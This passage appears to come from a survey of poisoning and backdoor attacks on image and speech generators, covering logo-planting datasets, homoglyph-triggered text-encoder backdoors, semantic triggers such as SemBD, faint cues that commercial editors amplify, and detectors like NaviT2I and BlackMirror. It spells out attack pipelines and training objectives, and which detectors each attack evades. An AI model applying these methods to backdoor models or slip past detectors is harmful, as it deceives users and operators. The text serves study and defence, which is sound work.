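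LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures, so it would miss about two in 10,000, and it flagged none of the clean pictures in the test. It works because Nightshade is public. Anyone can run the app on their own pictures and collect as many before-and-after pairs as they like. As Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, explain, LightShed uses such examples to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds something from it. This one learns to ignore the picture's content and rebuild only the perturbation, $\hat\delta$. LightShed then measures the entropy of the result, which is how varied its values are:

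$$H(\hat\delta)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the map with value $i$. A clean picture should give a nearly blank map with an entropy close to zero. If the entropy is above a threshold, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the perturbation, $x_{\text{clean}}=x-\hat\delta$.

The perturbations are also fairly regular. Martin and colleagues found that those from Glaze and Nightshade follow the picture's content and concentrate along its main directions of detail, instead of spreading out like random noise. A network can learn this structure even though people can't see it. Using both tools on one picture made the perturbations easier to detect.

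It is less clear whether LightShed can detect unknown kinds of poison. Foerster and colleagues write that a single LightShed model works across several perturbation techniques, while the University of Cambridge, where Foerster works, describes it as detecting "known poisoning techniques". Both statements are consistent with a detector that learns from examples. If an attacker keeps a new method private, the developer has no pairs to train on, though the method might leave similar traces if it uses a similar optimisation.

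One outside test raises doubts about LightShed even against a known tool. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used LightShed to clean cat pictures protected with Mist, another tool for artists, then trained a model on them. In over 85% of comparisons, participants preferred pictures from a model trained on the unprotected originals. Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist. But when a model was trained on Mist-protected pictures that had not been cleaned, participants did not rate its results significantly worse than those from the unprotected originals, so LightShed may have damaged the pictures. This part of the study also had only 15 participants.

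Pleimling and colleagues' own method needs no examples of the poison. They give the picture to an ordinary image-editing model with an instruction such as "Denoise the image", and the model redraws it without the perturbation. This weakened or removed all six protections they tested. One of them, SIREN, marks pictures so that their owner can detect a model trained on them. Denoising with the FLUX model cut SIREN's detection rate from 100% to 1.6%. Nightshade was not among the six, but it relies on the same kind of faint change, so the method would probably weaken it too. The main obstacles are the cost of redrawing hundreds of millions of pictures and the loss of some real detail.

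Another approach is to make the image encoder less sensitive, so that a faint perturbation can no longer make it encode a dog as a cat. This doesn't require finding the poisoned pictures first. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) proposes such an encoder and tests it against Nightshade while fine-tuning a model on 10,000 pictures.

Developers of protection tools update them to counter removal methods. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the Glaze team released version 2.1 after other researchers had stripped out Glaze's perturbations by adding noise to a picture and then enlarging it with an AI model. *GLEAN* reports promising results against version 2.1. In the long run, whoever is cleaning the data has the advantage. The person who perturbs a picture can't change the copies that crawlers have already collected, but a model developer can clean those copies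 years later with a better tool.

### Logos that nobody asked for

None of these removal methods would do much against Jang and colleagues' own attack, because it adds a visible object to the picture. The attack is meant to make a generator put a company's logo into pictures when the prompt doesn't ask for it. They noticed that a model learns to reproduce whatever recurs in its training pictures, even if the captions never mention it. After they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on pictures that all contained the same toy, the toy appeared in every picture they generated, including one of a campfire. Because no word in the captions accounts for the toy, the model presumably associates it with pictures in general.

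To hide a logo in existing pictures, they built an automatic pipeline:

1. They fine-tune an image generator on a few examples of the logo until it can draw it.
2. The generator adds a little noise to the target picture and redraws it with the instruction to include the logo, three times over. The logo gradually emerges where it fits, perhaps on a backpack or the back of a chair.
3. A detector finds the logo and marks its position. The program goes back to the original picture and redraws only that area, in the picture's own style, so that a black-and-white photo gets a black-and-white logo.
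4. The program enlarges the area and redraws the fine details, because the victim's model can only learn a logo that is accurate enough.

The attacker leaves the captions alone and uploads the collection to a dataset-sharing site. Jang and colleagues tested this with 3,000 pictures made by the Midjourney generator and a set of 78 tarot cards used to teach models an artistic style. When every training picture contained a logo, the logo appeared in 45% of new pictures after training on the Midjourney set and 40% after training on the tarot set, even though the prompts did not mention logos. When a quarter of the training pictures contained one, the rates fell to 10.5% and 14%.

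A trigger makes the attack much more efficient. In one version, Jang and colleagues added "4K, high quality", which many users type by habit, to the captions of the poisoned pictures. In another, they put the logo only into pictures of backpacks. The table shows how often the logo appeared in new pictures from models trained on the Midjourney set.

| Share of training pictures poisoned | No trigger | "4K, high quality" | "backpack" |
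|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | not tested | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | not tested | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | not tested | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | not tested | not tested |
| 100% | 45.0% | not tested | not tested |

Concept sparsity explains the difference. Without a trigger, every clean picture in the training set counteracts the logo, but when the logo is tied to backpacks, only clean pictures of backpacks do.

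An automatic detector produced these rates. Jang and colleagues showed people the pictures in which it had found a logo, and the people agreed 85% of the time. If the other 15% were false alarms, the true rate would be about 38%, not 45%.

Each participant judged whether 25 poisoned and 25 original pictures were fit for training, knowing that some might have been manipulated. They rejected few of the poisoned pictures, but easily spotted logos that the researchers had pasted in at random. GPT-4o rejected slightly more poisoned pictures than people did, but wrongly rejected nearly as many originals. The researchers had favoured busy pictures and dropped those where the logo looked unrealistic, such as snowfields. An attacker could do the same, but would then struggle to poison a whole dataset.

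The logos are much easier to find by looking at several pictures together. When given a group of pictures, GPT-4o often detected the repeated symbol, and after detecting it once, it kept doing so. Jang and colleagues consider this kind of check the only effective defence, but say it is currently too expensive for large datasets.

The attack mostly threatens people who fine-tune a model on a downloaded dataset. Poisoning a quarter of a 3,000-picture dataset takes 750 pictures, while poisoning a quarter of LAION-Aesthetic would take 150 million. But the logo can spread to other models if people share the generated pictures and others train on them. When Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on the output of a poisoned one, the second model also drew the logo.

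### Pieces of a picture and ordinary sentences

*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on the company that trains the generator. The attacker owns the copyright to a picture and wants the company's model to reproduce it, which would provide evidence for a lawsuit. Putting the whole picture into the training data could expose the scheme, so the method, SilentBadDiffusion, splits it into pieces and scatters them through the data.

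A language model that can read images lists the main elements of the original picture, usually four or five, and describes each with a short phrase. Another model cuts the elements out. An image generator then generates a new scene around each one, with a caption that contains that element's phrase. Each poisoned picture matches its caption, and a copy detector checks that none looks too much like the original. On average, even the closest poisoned picture resembled the original less than the closest clean picture did. The trigger is a prompt that combines all the phrases, which leads the model trained on the poisoned pictures to recombine the elements.

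Wang and colleagues counted a result as a copy if the detector scored its similarity above 0.5. When 10% of the training pictures were poisoned, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced copies in 33% of attempts with Pokémon pictures and 48% with Midjourney pictures. When about 118 poisoned pictures were mixed with 5,000 clean ones, the rate was 25%. It fell to 16% with 10,000 clean pictures and to 1.13% with 60,000, where the poisoned pictures made up 0.2% of the data. This may be enough for the intended purpose, since the attacker can generate thousands of pictures and needs only a few good copies. The attack would be a poor way to reach ordinary users, who are also unlikely to type the full trigger.

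The paper's title refers to a comparison of five versions of Stable Diffusion. With the Pokémon pictures, the rate rose from 8.6% for version 1.1 to 33% for version 1.4, presumably because better models are better at combining several described objects. The trend may not extend to newer designs, since all five versions are closely related and the rate was slightly lower for version 1.5 than for 1.4.

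*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, describes a backdoor that produces a harmful or inappropriate image when a prompt combines a particular synonym with a particular sentence structure. A training caption containing this trigger still describes its picture correctly. As in Nightshade, faint noise moves a harmless picture towards another subject in the model's compressed representation. The paper calls this the first clean-label backdoor for text-to-image models, although the pictures and captions in SilentBadDiffusion also matched.

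According to an automatically written summary on the website Papernotes, the attackers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a mix of 50 poisoned pictures and 3,300 clean ones, and the model then produced the payload in about 97% of attempts with the trigger. They also added clean pictures whose captions contained only the synonym or only the sentence structure. Without these, the backdoor activated more than 80% of the time when only half of the trigger was present. Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect in language models, where clean examples taught the model exactly what the trigger was.

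Adding noise to the training pictures stopped the attack but made them grainy. An editing model like the one Pleimling and colleagues used might remove the perturbation with less damage. Some image services also rewrite users' prompts before generating images, which would probably break up the sentence structure the backdoor requires. A user who triggered the backdoor by accident would know something had gone wrong, since one of the payloads replaces tableware with a handgun.

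### Has this happened to a commercial generator?

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a commercial image generator getting worse because of Nightshade, or drawing a logo or a protected picture because somebody planted it in the training data. In the experiments above, researchers poisoned only models they had trained or fine-tuned themselves.

People have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times in total, according to the University of Cambridge, but this doesn't show how many Nightshade pictures are online or how many have ended up in training data. Shan and colleagues' experiments also used a single wrong target for each subject. Artists who work independently may choose different targets for the same subject, which would make the poison less consistent and therefore weaker. Shan and colleagues also told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about the attack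 before publishing it, which gave those companies time to prepare.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred. Companies seldom publish their training data or explain why they abandoned a version of a model. A company that found its model producing cats when asked for dogs could go back to an earlier checkpoint, remove the suspicious pictures and train again without telling anyone.

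## Tampered image models and images that mislead editors

An attacker can build a backdoor into an open image model and upload the result under a name close to the original's, without having to get poisoned pictures past a developer's filters. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) showed that an attacker can do this by changing only the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, and leaving alone the parts that draw the picture. In the paper's example, a request for a boat on a lake works normally, but if somebody replaces an "o" with the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it, the model draws the singer Rick Astley instead.

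### Retraining the text encoder

A computer stores the Latin and the Cyrillic "o" as different characters, so the encoder receives different input even though the user sees the same word. Struppek and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4, which takes its text encoder from CLIP. Many other systems use this encoder too, usually without training it further, so a backdoor in it doesn't have to survive later training. The attack has four steps:

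1. The attacker makes two copies of the clean encoder. One, the "teacher", stays fixed. The other, the "student", will carry the backdoor.
2. The attacker takes ordinary captions and swaps in the Cyrillic letter. Training pushes the student to give these captions the numbers that the teacher gives to a target prompt, such as a description of Rick Astley.
3. With a second batch of captions, left unchanged, training pushes the student to give the same numbers as the teacher.
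4. The attacker puts the student into the image model in place of the original encoder.

Steps 2 and 3 happen together, as two parts of one training goal:

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w\in X'}d\big(E(w),\tilde E(w)\big)}_{\text{stay normal}}+\beta\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v\in X}d\big(E(y_t),\tilde E(v\oplus t)\big)}_{\text{hit the target}}$$

Here $E$ is the teacher and $\tilde E$ is the student. $w$ is an unchanged caption, $v\oplus t$ is a caption with the trigger added, and $y_t$ is the target prompt. The distance $d$ is small when two lists of numbers point in similar directions. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.1 and normally used 128 unchanged captions and 32 captions with the trigger in each training step.

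The attacker needs only a collection of English captions, with no pictures. Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single graphics card. An encoder with 32 backdoors, each with its own trigger character, still produced the intended pictures reliably and became only slightly worse at recognising objects. In a subtler version of the attack, the trigger adds one attribute, such as a black-and-white style, and leaves the rest of the prompt intact. Both versions sometimes failed. Some pictures kept traces of the original request, and the attribute version couldn't change celebrities' appearance much.

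People are unlikely to type a Cyrillic "o" into an English prompt by accident, so the attacker also has to supply the prompt. Struppek and colleagues suggest offering a tool that claims to improve people's prompts, or posting prompts for people to copy. An image service could scan for stray non-Latin letters, but this would miss backdoors triggered by an emoji or an ordinary word. The same training method can also make a model safer. When the researchers used words related to nudity as triggers and empty text as the target, the encoder largely stopped passing those words on to the image model.

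Some image generators look up reference pictures in a collection before they draw, which lets a smaller model handle more subjects but gives attackers another part to target. In BadRDM, an attack published in 2025, the attacker adds a few chosen pictures to the collection and trains the search component to retrieve them when a prompt contains a trigger. The generator bases its drawing on whatever the search returns, so the attacker doesn't need to change its weights, and someone who inspected only the generator would find nothing wrong. Deleting the planted pictures should stop the trigger from producing the attacker's intended images, but the operator would have to find them first.

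### From odd characters to ordinary meanings

Later attacks dropped the odd characters. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used everyday words such as "cat" in prompts like "A mouse and a cat". Common words are harder to use as triggers because the model has learned their meaning from a huge number of images and has to unlearn it. The researchers slightly perturbed the attacker's target pictures so that CLIP would score them as a better match for the prompt. With ten such examples, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. But several of the target pictures, such as a chessboard or a block of solid colour, were ones a user would reject at once.

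Defenders can search for a trigger word, so an attacker would do better with a trigger that has no fixed wording, but early attempts went badly. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, tried to plant a backdoor that would respond to any prompt written in the style of the Bible. It worked in only 28.5% of attempts and also activated on 16.3% of ordinary prompts. They suspected that image models are not very good at picking up features like writing style.

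Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, present SemBD, an attack triggered by the meaning of a prompt instead of its style. The trigger is a combination of subject, action, object and scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. "Across the yard, a cat gracefully pursued the butterfly" activates the backdoor, and so does a version with emoji in place of the nouns.

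SemBD changes the cross-attention layers, where the denoiser consults the prompt. For each word, these layers compute a "key", which determines which parts of the picture the word affects, and a "value", which determines what it contributes there. Two matrices in each layer produce the keys and values from the encoder's output. The attacker edits only these matrices. Leaving out some weighting factors, the training goal for a matrix $W$ and its edited version $W'$ is

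$$\sum_i\|W'c_i-Wc^*\|^2+\lambda\sum_j\|W'r_j-Wr_j\|^2$$

where the $c_i$ are the encoded versions of 11 sentences that all describe the trigger scene, $c^*$ is the encoded target prompt, and the $r_j$ are fragments of the trigger sentences. The first sum makes every wording of the scene look like the target. The second keeps the model normal when a prompt contains only part of the scene. Without it, incomplete prompts set off the backdoor 78% of the time in Stable Diffusion 1.5. With $\lambda=0.5$, this fell to 3%.

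Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 new descriptions of the scene, and all of them triggered the backdoor. On ordinary prompts, the tampered model's FID score was 23.8, compared with 24.5 for the original (lower is better). Prompts that left out the subject still triggered the backdoor in 38% of cases in the larger model, Stable Diffusion XL, compared with 7% in version 1.5, so a tester is more likely to find the backdoor by accident in the larger model.

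The backdoor also survived attempts to remove it without knowing the trigger. After further training on clean pictures, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. Pruning (deleting) 30% of the model's weights had little effect. Pruning 50% disabled the backdoor completely but roughly doubled the FID score, so the model was no longer much use.

Ordinary users can trigger this kind of backdoor without the attacker's help, but they will rarely do so if the trigger is a scene as specific as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden.

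### A slant in who or what the model draws

A payload can also add attributes to an otherwise correct picture. In one example, Struppek and colleagues made the word "male" the trigger, so that the model still drew men but always with the added attributes. They warn that an attacker could strengthen gender or racial stereotypes this way without users noticing.

Their idea came from a weakness that clean models already have. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Struppek et al., 2023) showed that a look-alike letter from another script can pull a picture towards the culture associated with that script, and traced the effect to the text encoder. A backdoor lets the attacker choose the bias and the words that trigger it. Another 2025 paper, *Backdooring Bias into Stable Diffusion Models*, uses combinations of ordinary words that users may well type by chance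 as triggers, and the biased pictures still match their prompts.

This kind of payload is very hard to notice from a single picture. Suppose a model normally draws a woman in half of its pictures of doctors, and a backdoor lowers this to 40% whenever the prompt mentions a certain hospital. Each picture still shows a doctor at that hospital. Even a tester who already suspects the hospital's name would need about

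$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5\cdot0.5}+0.84\sqrt{0.4\cdot0.6}}{0.5-0.4}\right)^2\approx194$$

pictures for an 80% chance of detecting the change with an ordinary significance test. The tester would also have to know that half was the normal share. A user who makes three pictures for a brochure has no chance of detecting it.

### A faint logo that an editor enlarges

In the attacks above, the tampered model draws the payload. Sun, Rajan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification*, found that an untampered model can draw it instead. In their attack, CuePoison, a tampered generator puts a logo in its pictures, too faint for most people to see. If the user later edits the picture with a commercial model, that model may make the logo clear. In one example, a user generates a picture of a plate of sushi and then asks Gemini to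 change the setting to a sushi restaurant. The new restaurant has a McDonald's logo, although neither request mentioned a brand.

An editing model uses both the picture and the instruction. If the instruction doesn't specify a detail, such as the make of a car, the model fills it in using cues from the picture, which can include a faint logo. The attacker controls neither the model nor the instruction.

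The researchers first placed the logos by hand, to find out when the effect occurs. They shifted the colour values of the pixels inside a logo's outline by a fixed number of levels out of 255, which they call the injection strength. At strength 2, with a Mercedes-Benz logo and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the editor, they ran two comparisons on 100 scenes:

- The instruction has to be related to the logo. Gemini drew the logo in 45% of edits that added a car, but in only 3% of edits that added a laptop.
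- The background has to be plain. The same car edits produced the logo in 45% of pictures with plain backgrounds and 1% of pictures with textured ones, presumably because such a small shift gets lost in the texture.

They then tried six patterns at higher strengths and asked 30 volunteers whether they could see them before editing. At strength 5, the volunteers missed 70–88% of the hidden patterns, depending on the pattern. At strength 10, they missed 30–67%. When volunteers had missed a pattern at strength 5, Gemini drew it 47 percentage points more often, on average, than in pictures without a hidden pattern. The volunteers were looking for a particular pattern, so people who don't expect one would probably miss more.

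A real attacker can't retouch each picture by hand, so the generator has to learn to draw the faint logo. Sun and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for FLUX.1-dev on pictures with plain backgrounds. They made copies of each picture with the logo at strengths 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2. They trained on the strongest copies first so the model could learn the logo's shape, then moved to fainter ones while keeping some strong copies so it wouldn't forget.

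Normal training would mostly ignore such a faint mark, because it contributes almost nothing to the total error. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the cells of the compressed picture that overlap the logo:

$$\text{training error}=\frac{w_1e_1+w_2e_2+\dots+w_ne_n}{w_1+w_2+\dots+w_n},\qquad w_i=1+\lambda(\delta)\,M_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the squared gap between the model's prediction for cell $i$ and the correct value, and $M_i$ marks where the logo is. The factor $\lambda(\delta)$ grows as the strength $\delta$ falls. They also added penalties on the finished pixels. One penalizes any difference between $\delta$ and the shift inside the outline, and another penalizes changes just outside the outline. Without the penalty on outside changes, the model could have brightened the whole area.

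The tampered generators put the pattern into 84% of their pictures. When the researchers gave those pictures to an editor with a related instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash drew the pattern in 61% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 53%. Both rates are averages of the volunteers' judgements and GPT-5.1's. Multiplying 84% by the mean of the two editors' rates gives an end-to-end success rate of about 48%.

That rate overestimates how often a user would be fooled. It covers only instructions related to the pattern, and it includes pictures in which people noticed the pattern before editing. It also includes some patterns that the editor would have drawn anyway. In the tests with patterns placed by hand, Gemini drew the pattern in 13% of pictures that had no hidden pattern.

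The measured success rate also depends on who judges the pictures. Among pictures with a hidden pattern, volunteers missed the pattern before editing but saw it afterwards in 40% of cases when Gemini was the editor and 20% when GPT-5.1 was. When GPT-5.1 judged the results instead, the rate for its own edits was 42.5%. By the volunteers' judgments, the full attack worked unnoticed on about a third of all pictures from the tampered generators with Gemini and a sixth with GPT-5.1, even though the attacker never touched the editor.

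The patterns still had some effect after ordinary handling of the pictures. For patterns placed by hand, the increase in Gemini's rate fell from 49 percentage points to 17 after the researchers resized the pictures, took screenshots of them, or compressed and rebuilt them with an image model. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 don't establish whether newer editors are easier or harder to mislead.

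Three of the six patterns were logos, and the others were drawings of a dragon, a tornado and Mount Fuji. The dragon pattern was meant to make an editor draw a snake-like Eastern dragon instead of a Western one. A user who asked for a dragon would have no reason to complain about either. CuePoison can therefore slant what people get, as Silent Branding does with logos, but without anything visible in the first picture. Users can probably protect themselves partly by being specific, such as by asking for a car without a badge, because the attack exploits details the instruction leaves open.

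### Checking prompts for triggers

Most detectors for backdoored image models look for triggers, so they can't detect CuePoison, which works without one. These detectors differ mainly in what the user needs access to.

NaviT2I, the detector that Zhai and colleagues built, runs on the operator's side. It needs the model's weights and a few clean prompts. It blanks out each meaningful word of a prompt in turn and runs only the first denoising step, because the prompt has its greatest influence there. For each word $k$ it computes

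$$V_k=\frac{\text{change in the model's internal activity}}{\text{change in the encoded prompt}}$$

A trigger word should affect the model far more than its meaning warrants. NaviT2I divides the highest $V_k$ in the prompt by the average of the values below the top quarter, and flags the prompt if the result is unusually high for a clean prompt. On a test set in which half the prompts contained triggers, it classified 89% correctly on average across eight kinds of backdoor. The worst result was 72%, for a backdoor triggered by "beautiful cat". The check took 1.2 seconds per prompt, about a sixth as long as the earlier detector T2IShield.

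SemBD mostly defeats this check because no single word acts as the trigger. Chen and colleagues tested SemBD against NaviT2I and two older detectors, T2IShield and UFID. T2IShield, which has two versions, looks for unusual patterns in how the words of a prompt influence the picture. UFID generates pictures from several variations of a prompt and checks whether they are suspiciously alike. The table shows how often each detector raised an alarm.

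| Detector | Untampered model (false alarms) | SemBD, several objects in the payload | SemBD, one object in the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 9.8% | 12.0% | 34.0% |
| UFID | 18.7% | 20.1% | 15.7% |
| T2IShield, first version | 11.4% | 25.8% | 100% |
| T2IShield, second version | 5.4% | 2.0% | 98.0% |

When the payload contained several objects, three of the four detectors raised barely more alarms than on a clean model, or fewer. T2IShield catches a single-object payload much more easily, because every word of the prompt then points towards the same thing. The choice of payload therefore matters about as much as the choice of trigger.

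SET, a newer backdoor detector described in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), multiplies the scores in the model's cross-attention layers by various factors and measures how the model's internal response changes during denoising. A clean prompt usually produces a small, smooth shift, while a triggered prompt tends to produce a larger, less regular one. SET learns the normal range from a small set of clean prompts, so it needs no knowledge of the attack, but it does need access to the model's internals. Its average accuracy was 6.5% higher than the best earlier detector's, and the gains were largest against triggers hidden in natural sentences.

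False alarms are a serious problem for all these checks. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger and a detector wrongly flags 10% of clean prompts, the operator gets about a thousand false alarms for each real one. That may be tolerable if an alarm only makes the system generate the image with a different model, but people couldn't review every alarm.

### Comparing the picture with the request

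Someone who uses an image model through a website can't see its weights. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tampering detector that needs only prompts and pictures. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A vision model lists the objects in the picture several times, and the detector keeps those in at least half of the lists. It treats any object that appears in only one of the two final lists as suspicious.

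Most such mismatches are ordinary errors, since image models often add a tree or leave out an umbrella. BlackMirror therefore removes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates five more pictures, and checks whether the mismatch persists. If "dog" keeps producing a cat whatever else is in the prompt, a backdoor is likely. This second stage cut the share of clean prompts wrongly flagged from 93% to 15%, and with it the detector caught 95% of triggered prompts.

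These tests covered replaced objects, added patches, changed styles and fixed pictures, all of which visibly differ from the request. BlackMirror would probably miss a model that had been altered to show doctors as men slightly more often, since each picture would still match a prompt for a doctor. Generating the five extra pictures also takes too much computation to do for every request, though a customer could use BlackMirror to test a service before relying on it.

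### Traces in the weights and damage near the target

A company that has downloaded a model can inspect the model itself for backdoors. *STEDiff*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, looks for two traces of backdoor training. The training tends to concentrate changes in certain weights, and only some of the denoising steps play a large part in it. In the best case, a detector using both traces found 99.8% of backdoors. These findings also help attackers. By training only those weights and steps, the researchers planted backdoors up to 15 times faster and with 82% less memory. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) checks whether the model's noise predictions stay consistent from one denoising step to the next.

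A tampered encoder can also show signs of tampering without the trigger. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) repeated the attack from *Rickrolling the Artist* with a black-and-white style as the target. When they prompted the tampered model for "a black and white photo of a cat", without the trigger, it produced a cat in colour because the backdoor had damaged its ability to produce the target style.

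They measured the damage by comparing how the clean and the tampered encoder represent the same prompt $x$:

$$\text{SDS}(x)=1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),f_{\text{tampered}}(x)\big)$$

A score of zero means the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The average score for 120 differently worded prompts asking for black-and-white pictures was 9.4 times as high as for 120 similar prompts that didn't ask for them. When the target was a blurry style, it was 3.2 times as high.

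The researchers attribute this to a conflict between the attack's two training goals near the target. One goal pulls many kinds of triggered captions towards "black-and-white photo", while the other protects ordinary captions, few of which mention black and white. The prompts in between shift as well. Standard tests miss the damage because hardly any of their prompts ask for this style.

The effect depends on the attack. When the target was a dog, pictures for related prompts such as "a puppy" did not get significantly worse on average. Chen and Zhu say the worst-affected dog prompts still suffered, but their figures barely support this. In the worst 5% of cases the loss was slightly larger than for unrelated prompts, and in the worst 1% it was slightly smaller. An attack that adds one new word to the model's vocabulary and leaves the rest of the encoder unchanged also did little damage.

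To compute this score, a tester needs a clean copy of the encoder. If the model is supposed to contain the standard CLIP encoder, the tester can download that encoder and check whether the two files are identical. Testing is much harder if the uploader says they improved the encoder, because honest training changes it too. Chen and Zhu also argue that making a model ignore the trigger doesn't repair the surrounding damage, so a user of a "cleaned" model could still get colour pictures when they ask for black and white.

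### Why a provenance label doesn't help much

Companies increasingly label pictures to show where they came from. Sun and colleagues mention two such schemes. C2PA attaches a record of how a picture was made and edited, and SynthID hides a faint signal in the picture that a detector can find later. Both can help show that a picture came from an AI model, but neither checks whether the picture matches the user's request.

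If both models in a CuePoison attack kept complete C2PA records, the finished picture would have an accurate record of the generator and editor used. The picture would still contain the unwanted logo, and the record might even make it seem more trustworthy. But if many people complained about the same logo, an investigator could use the records to trace all their pictures to one generator.

Signatures on model files have a similar limit. They can let users check that a downloaded model is exactly what its publisher released, which would stop an attacker from passing off a tampered copy as the original. They do not protect users if the publisher planted the backdoor or unknowingly built the model on someone else's tampered encoder.

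## Misleading speech and sound

Attacks on audio systems can harm a user in three ways. A speech generator can produce the right words in the wrong voice. An audio generator can produce words or music that nobody asked for. A model that processes recordings can give a wrong answer about what someone said.

### The right words in the wrong voice

A zero-shot text-to-speech system copies a new voice from a short recording, without further training. Its speaker encoder turns the recording into a speaker embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the voice, and a generator then speaks the user's text in that voice. Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defenses in Speaker Embedding...*, perturbed one person's recording so that the system would copy somebody else. In simplified form, the attacker looks for

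$$\max_\delta\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x_{\text{target}})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_t|\delta(t)|\le\epsilon$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $x$ is the user's recording, $x_{\text{target}}$ is a recording of the other person, and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The researchers set $\epsilon$ to 5% of the recording's loudest peak. The attacker needs the encoder's weights to calculate the perturbation.

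Li and colleagues attacked a conventional system and one built on a language model, using two methods with 2,560 perturbed recordings each. The target speaker was the best match for the embedding of every recording perturbed with the stronger method, and of more than 99% of those perturbed with the weaker one.

These rates describe the embedding rather than the generated speech. In the conventional system, the perturbed recordings had an average similarity of 0.96 to the target voice, where 1 is a perfect match, but the generated speech scored only 0.31. This system copies voices poorly even without an attack, scoring 0.37 against the person it was supposed to copy, so the attack made it copy the wrong person nearly as well as it normally copies the right one. The language-model system was harder to mislead. Its speech scored 0.38 against the target, compared with 0.57 for a normal copy.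 The study had no listening test, so it is unclear whether people would recognise the target or notice the perturbation.

The researchers tested two defences. In adversarial training, the developer fine-tunes the encoder on perturbed recordings labelled with the true speaker, then retrains the generator. On the conventional system, this cut the stronger attack's success rate from 100% to 4%, but the encoder's error rate at telling speakers apart rose from about 1% to 4.6%. Training on the weaker attack raised the error rate only to 2.4%, but the stronger attack still worked 38% of the time.

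The other defence, purification, requires no retraining. A diffusion model adds noise to the recording and then removes it, along with much of the perturbation. The stronger attack then succeeded only 2% of the time on the conventional system. But the encoder matched the recording to its true speaker in only 84% of cases, and in 14% it matched a third person. The generated speech scored 0.15 against the right speaker, less than half the normal figure, so purification prevents impersonation but does not restore the user's own voice. Because purification also damages clean recordings, Li and colleagues put a detector in front of it. The detector caught every perturbed recording of the kinds it had trained on, but they have not tested it on other kinds.

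A backdoor can change a speech generator's tone instead of its voice. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) describes a text-to-speech model that reads ordinary text neutrally but switches to an unnatural tone, such as a slow and sleepy one, when the text contains a trigger. The model is trained on texts written by GPT-4o and read aloud by another speech model, in the unnatural tone if they contain the trigger. On a leaderboard that hides the models' names, the attacker can identify the model by entering the trigger and listening for that tone. Users would notice a sleepy tone, but the same method could presumably produce a subtler change, such as a doubtful tone whenever the model reads one company's name.

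### Words and music that nobody asked for

Published attacks that make a speech generator say different words seem to be rare. *TTSlow* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly similar attack, which makes a generator keep producing output. SpeechT5, one of the two models tested, predicts at each step whether to stop, and the attack searches for inputs that make stopping less likely. In one example, the output grew from 1.75 seconds to about 4.5. The average attack success rate was 90%.

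The attack changes either the text or the speaker embedding. The text version replaces about 5% of the characters with other letters or with look-alikes, which Struppek and colleagues used to trigger backdoors in image models. Replacing a letter can also change the meaning, as in one example that turns "I have a puppy" into "I hate a puppy", which most users would notice. The other version alters the embedding directly, so the attacker needs access to the system's internals and can't just supply a doctored recording.

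Some music generators look up captions of existing pieces that resemble the user's request and use them as extra guidance. *Mental Damage* (2026) describes an attacker who adds music with malicious captions to the public sources from which an operator builds the caption collection. Someone who asks for calm background music for studying could then get horror-film music. As in BadRDM, the attack on image generators that look up reference pictures, the attacker doesn't modify the generator. Listeners would easily notice the wrong kind of music, so this payload is better suited to sabotage than to deception.

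Voice-conversion models make one person's recorded speech sound like another person's. Backdoors in these models appear to be rare or unpublished. However, *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that used voice conversion to create backdoor triggers for small speech classifiers.

In 2024, IBM demonstrated how a language model could alter words in a live call. A program between the two callers transcribed the conversation, the language model replaced one caller's bank account number, and a clone of that person's voice spoke the new number. The speech generator worked as designed, so the attack depended on access to the call. Since then, researchers have built the alteration into the speech model, which removes the need to intercept a call.

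### Backdoors in models that interpret speech

A speech language model has three main parts: an audio encoder that turns a recording into numbers, a connector that converts these into a form a language model can use, and the language model, which answers questions about the recording. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in such a model to find out which part carries them.

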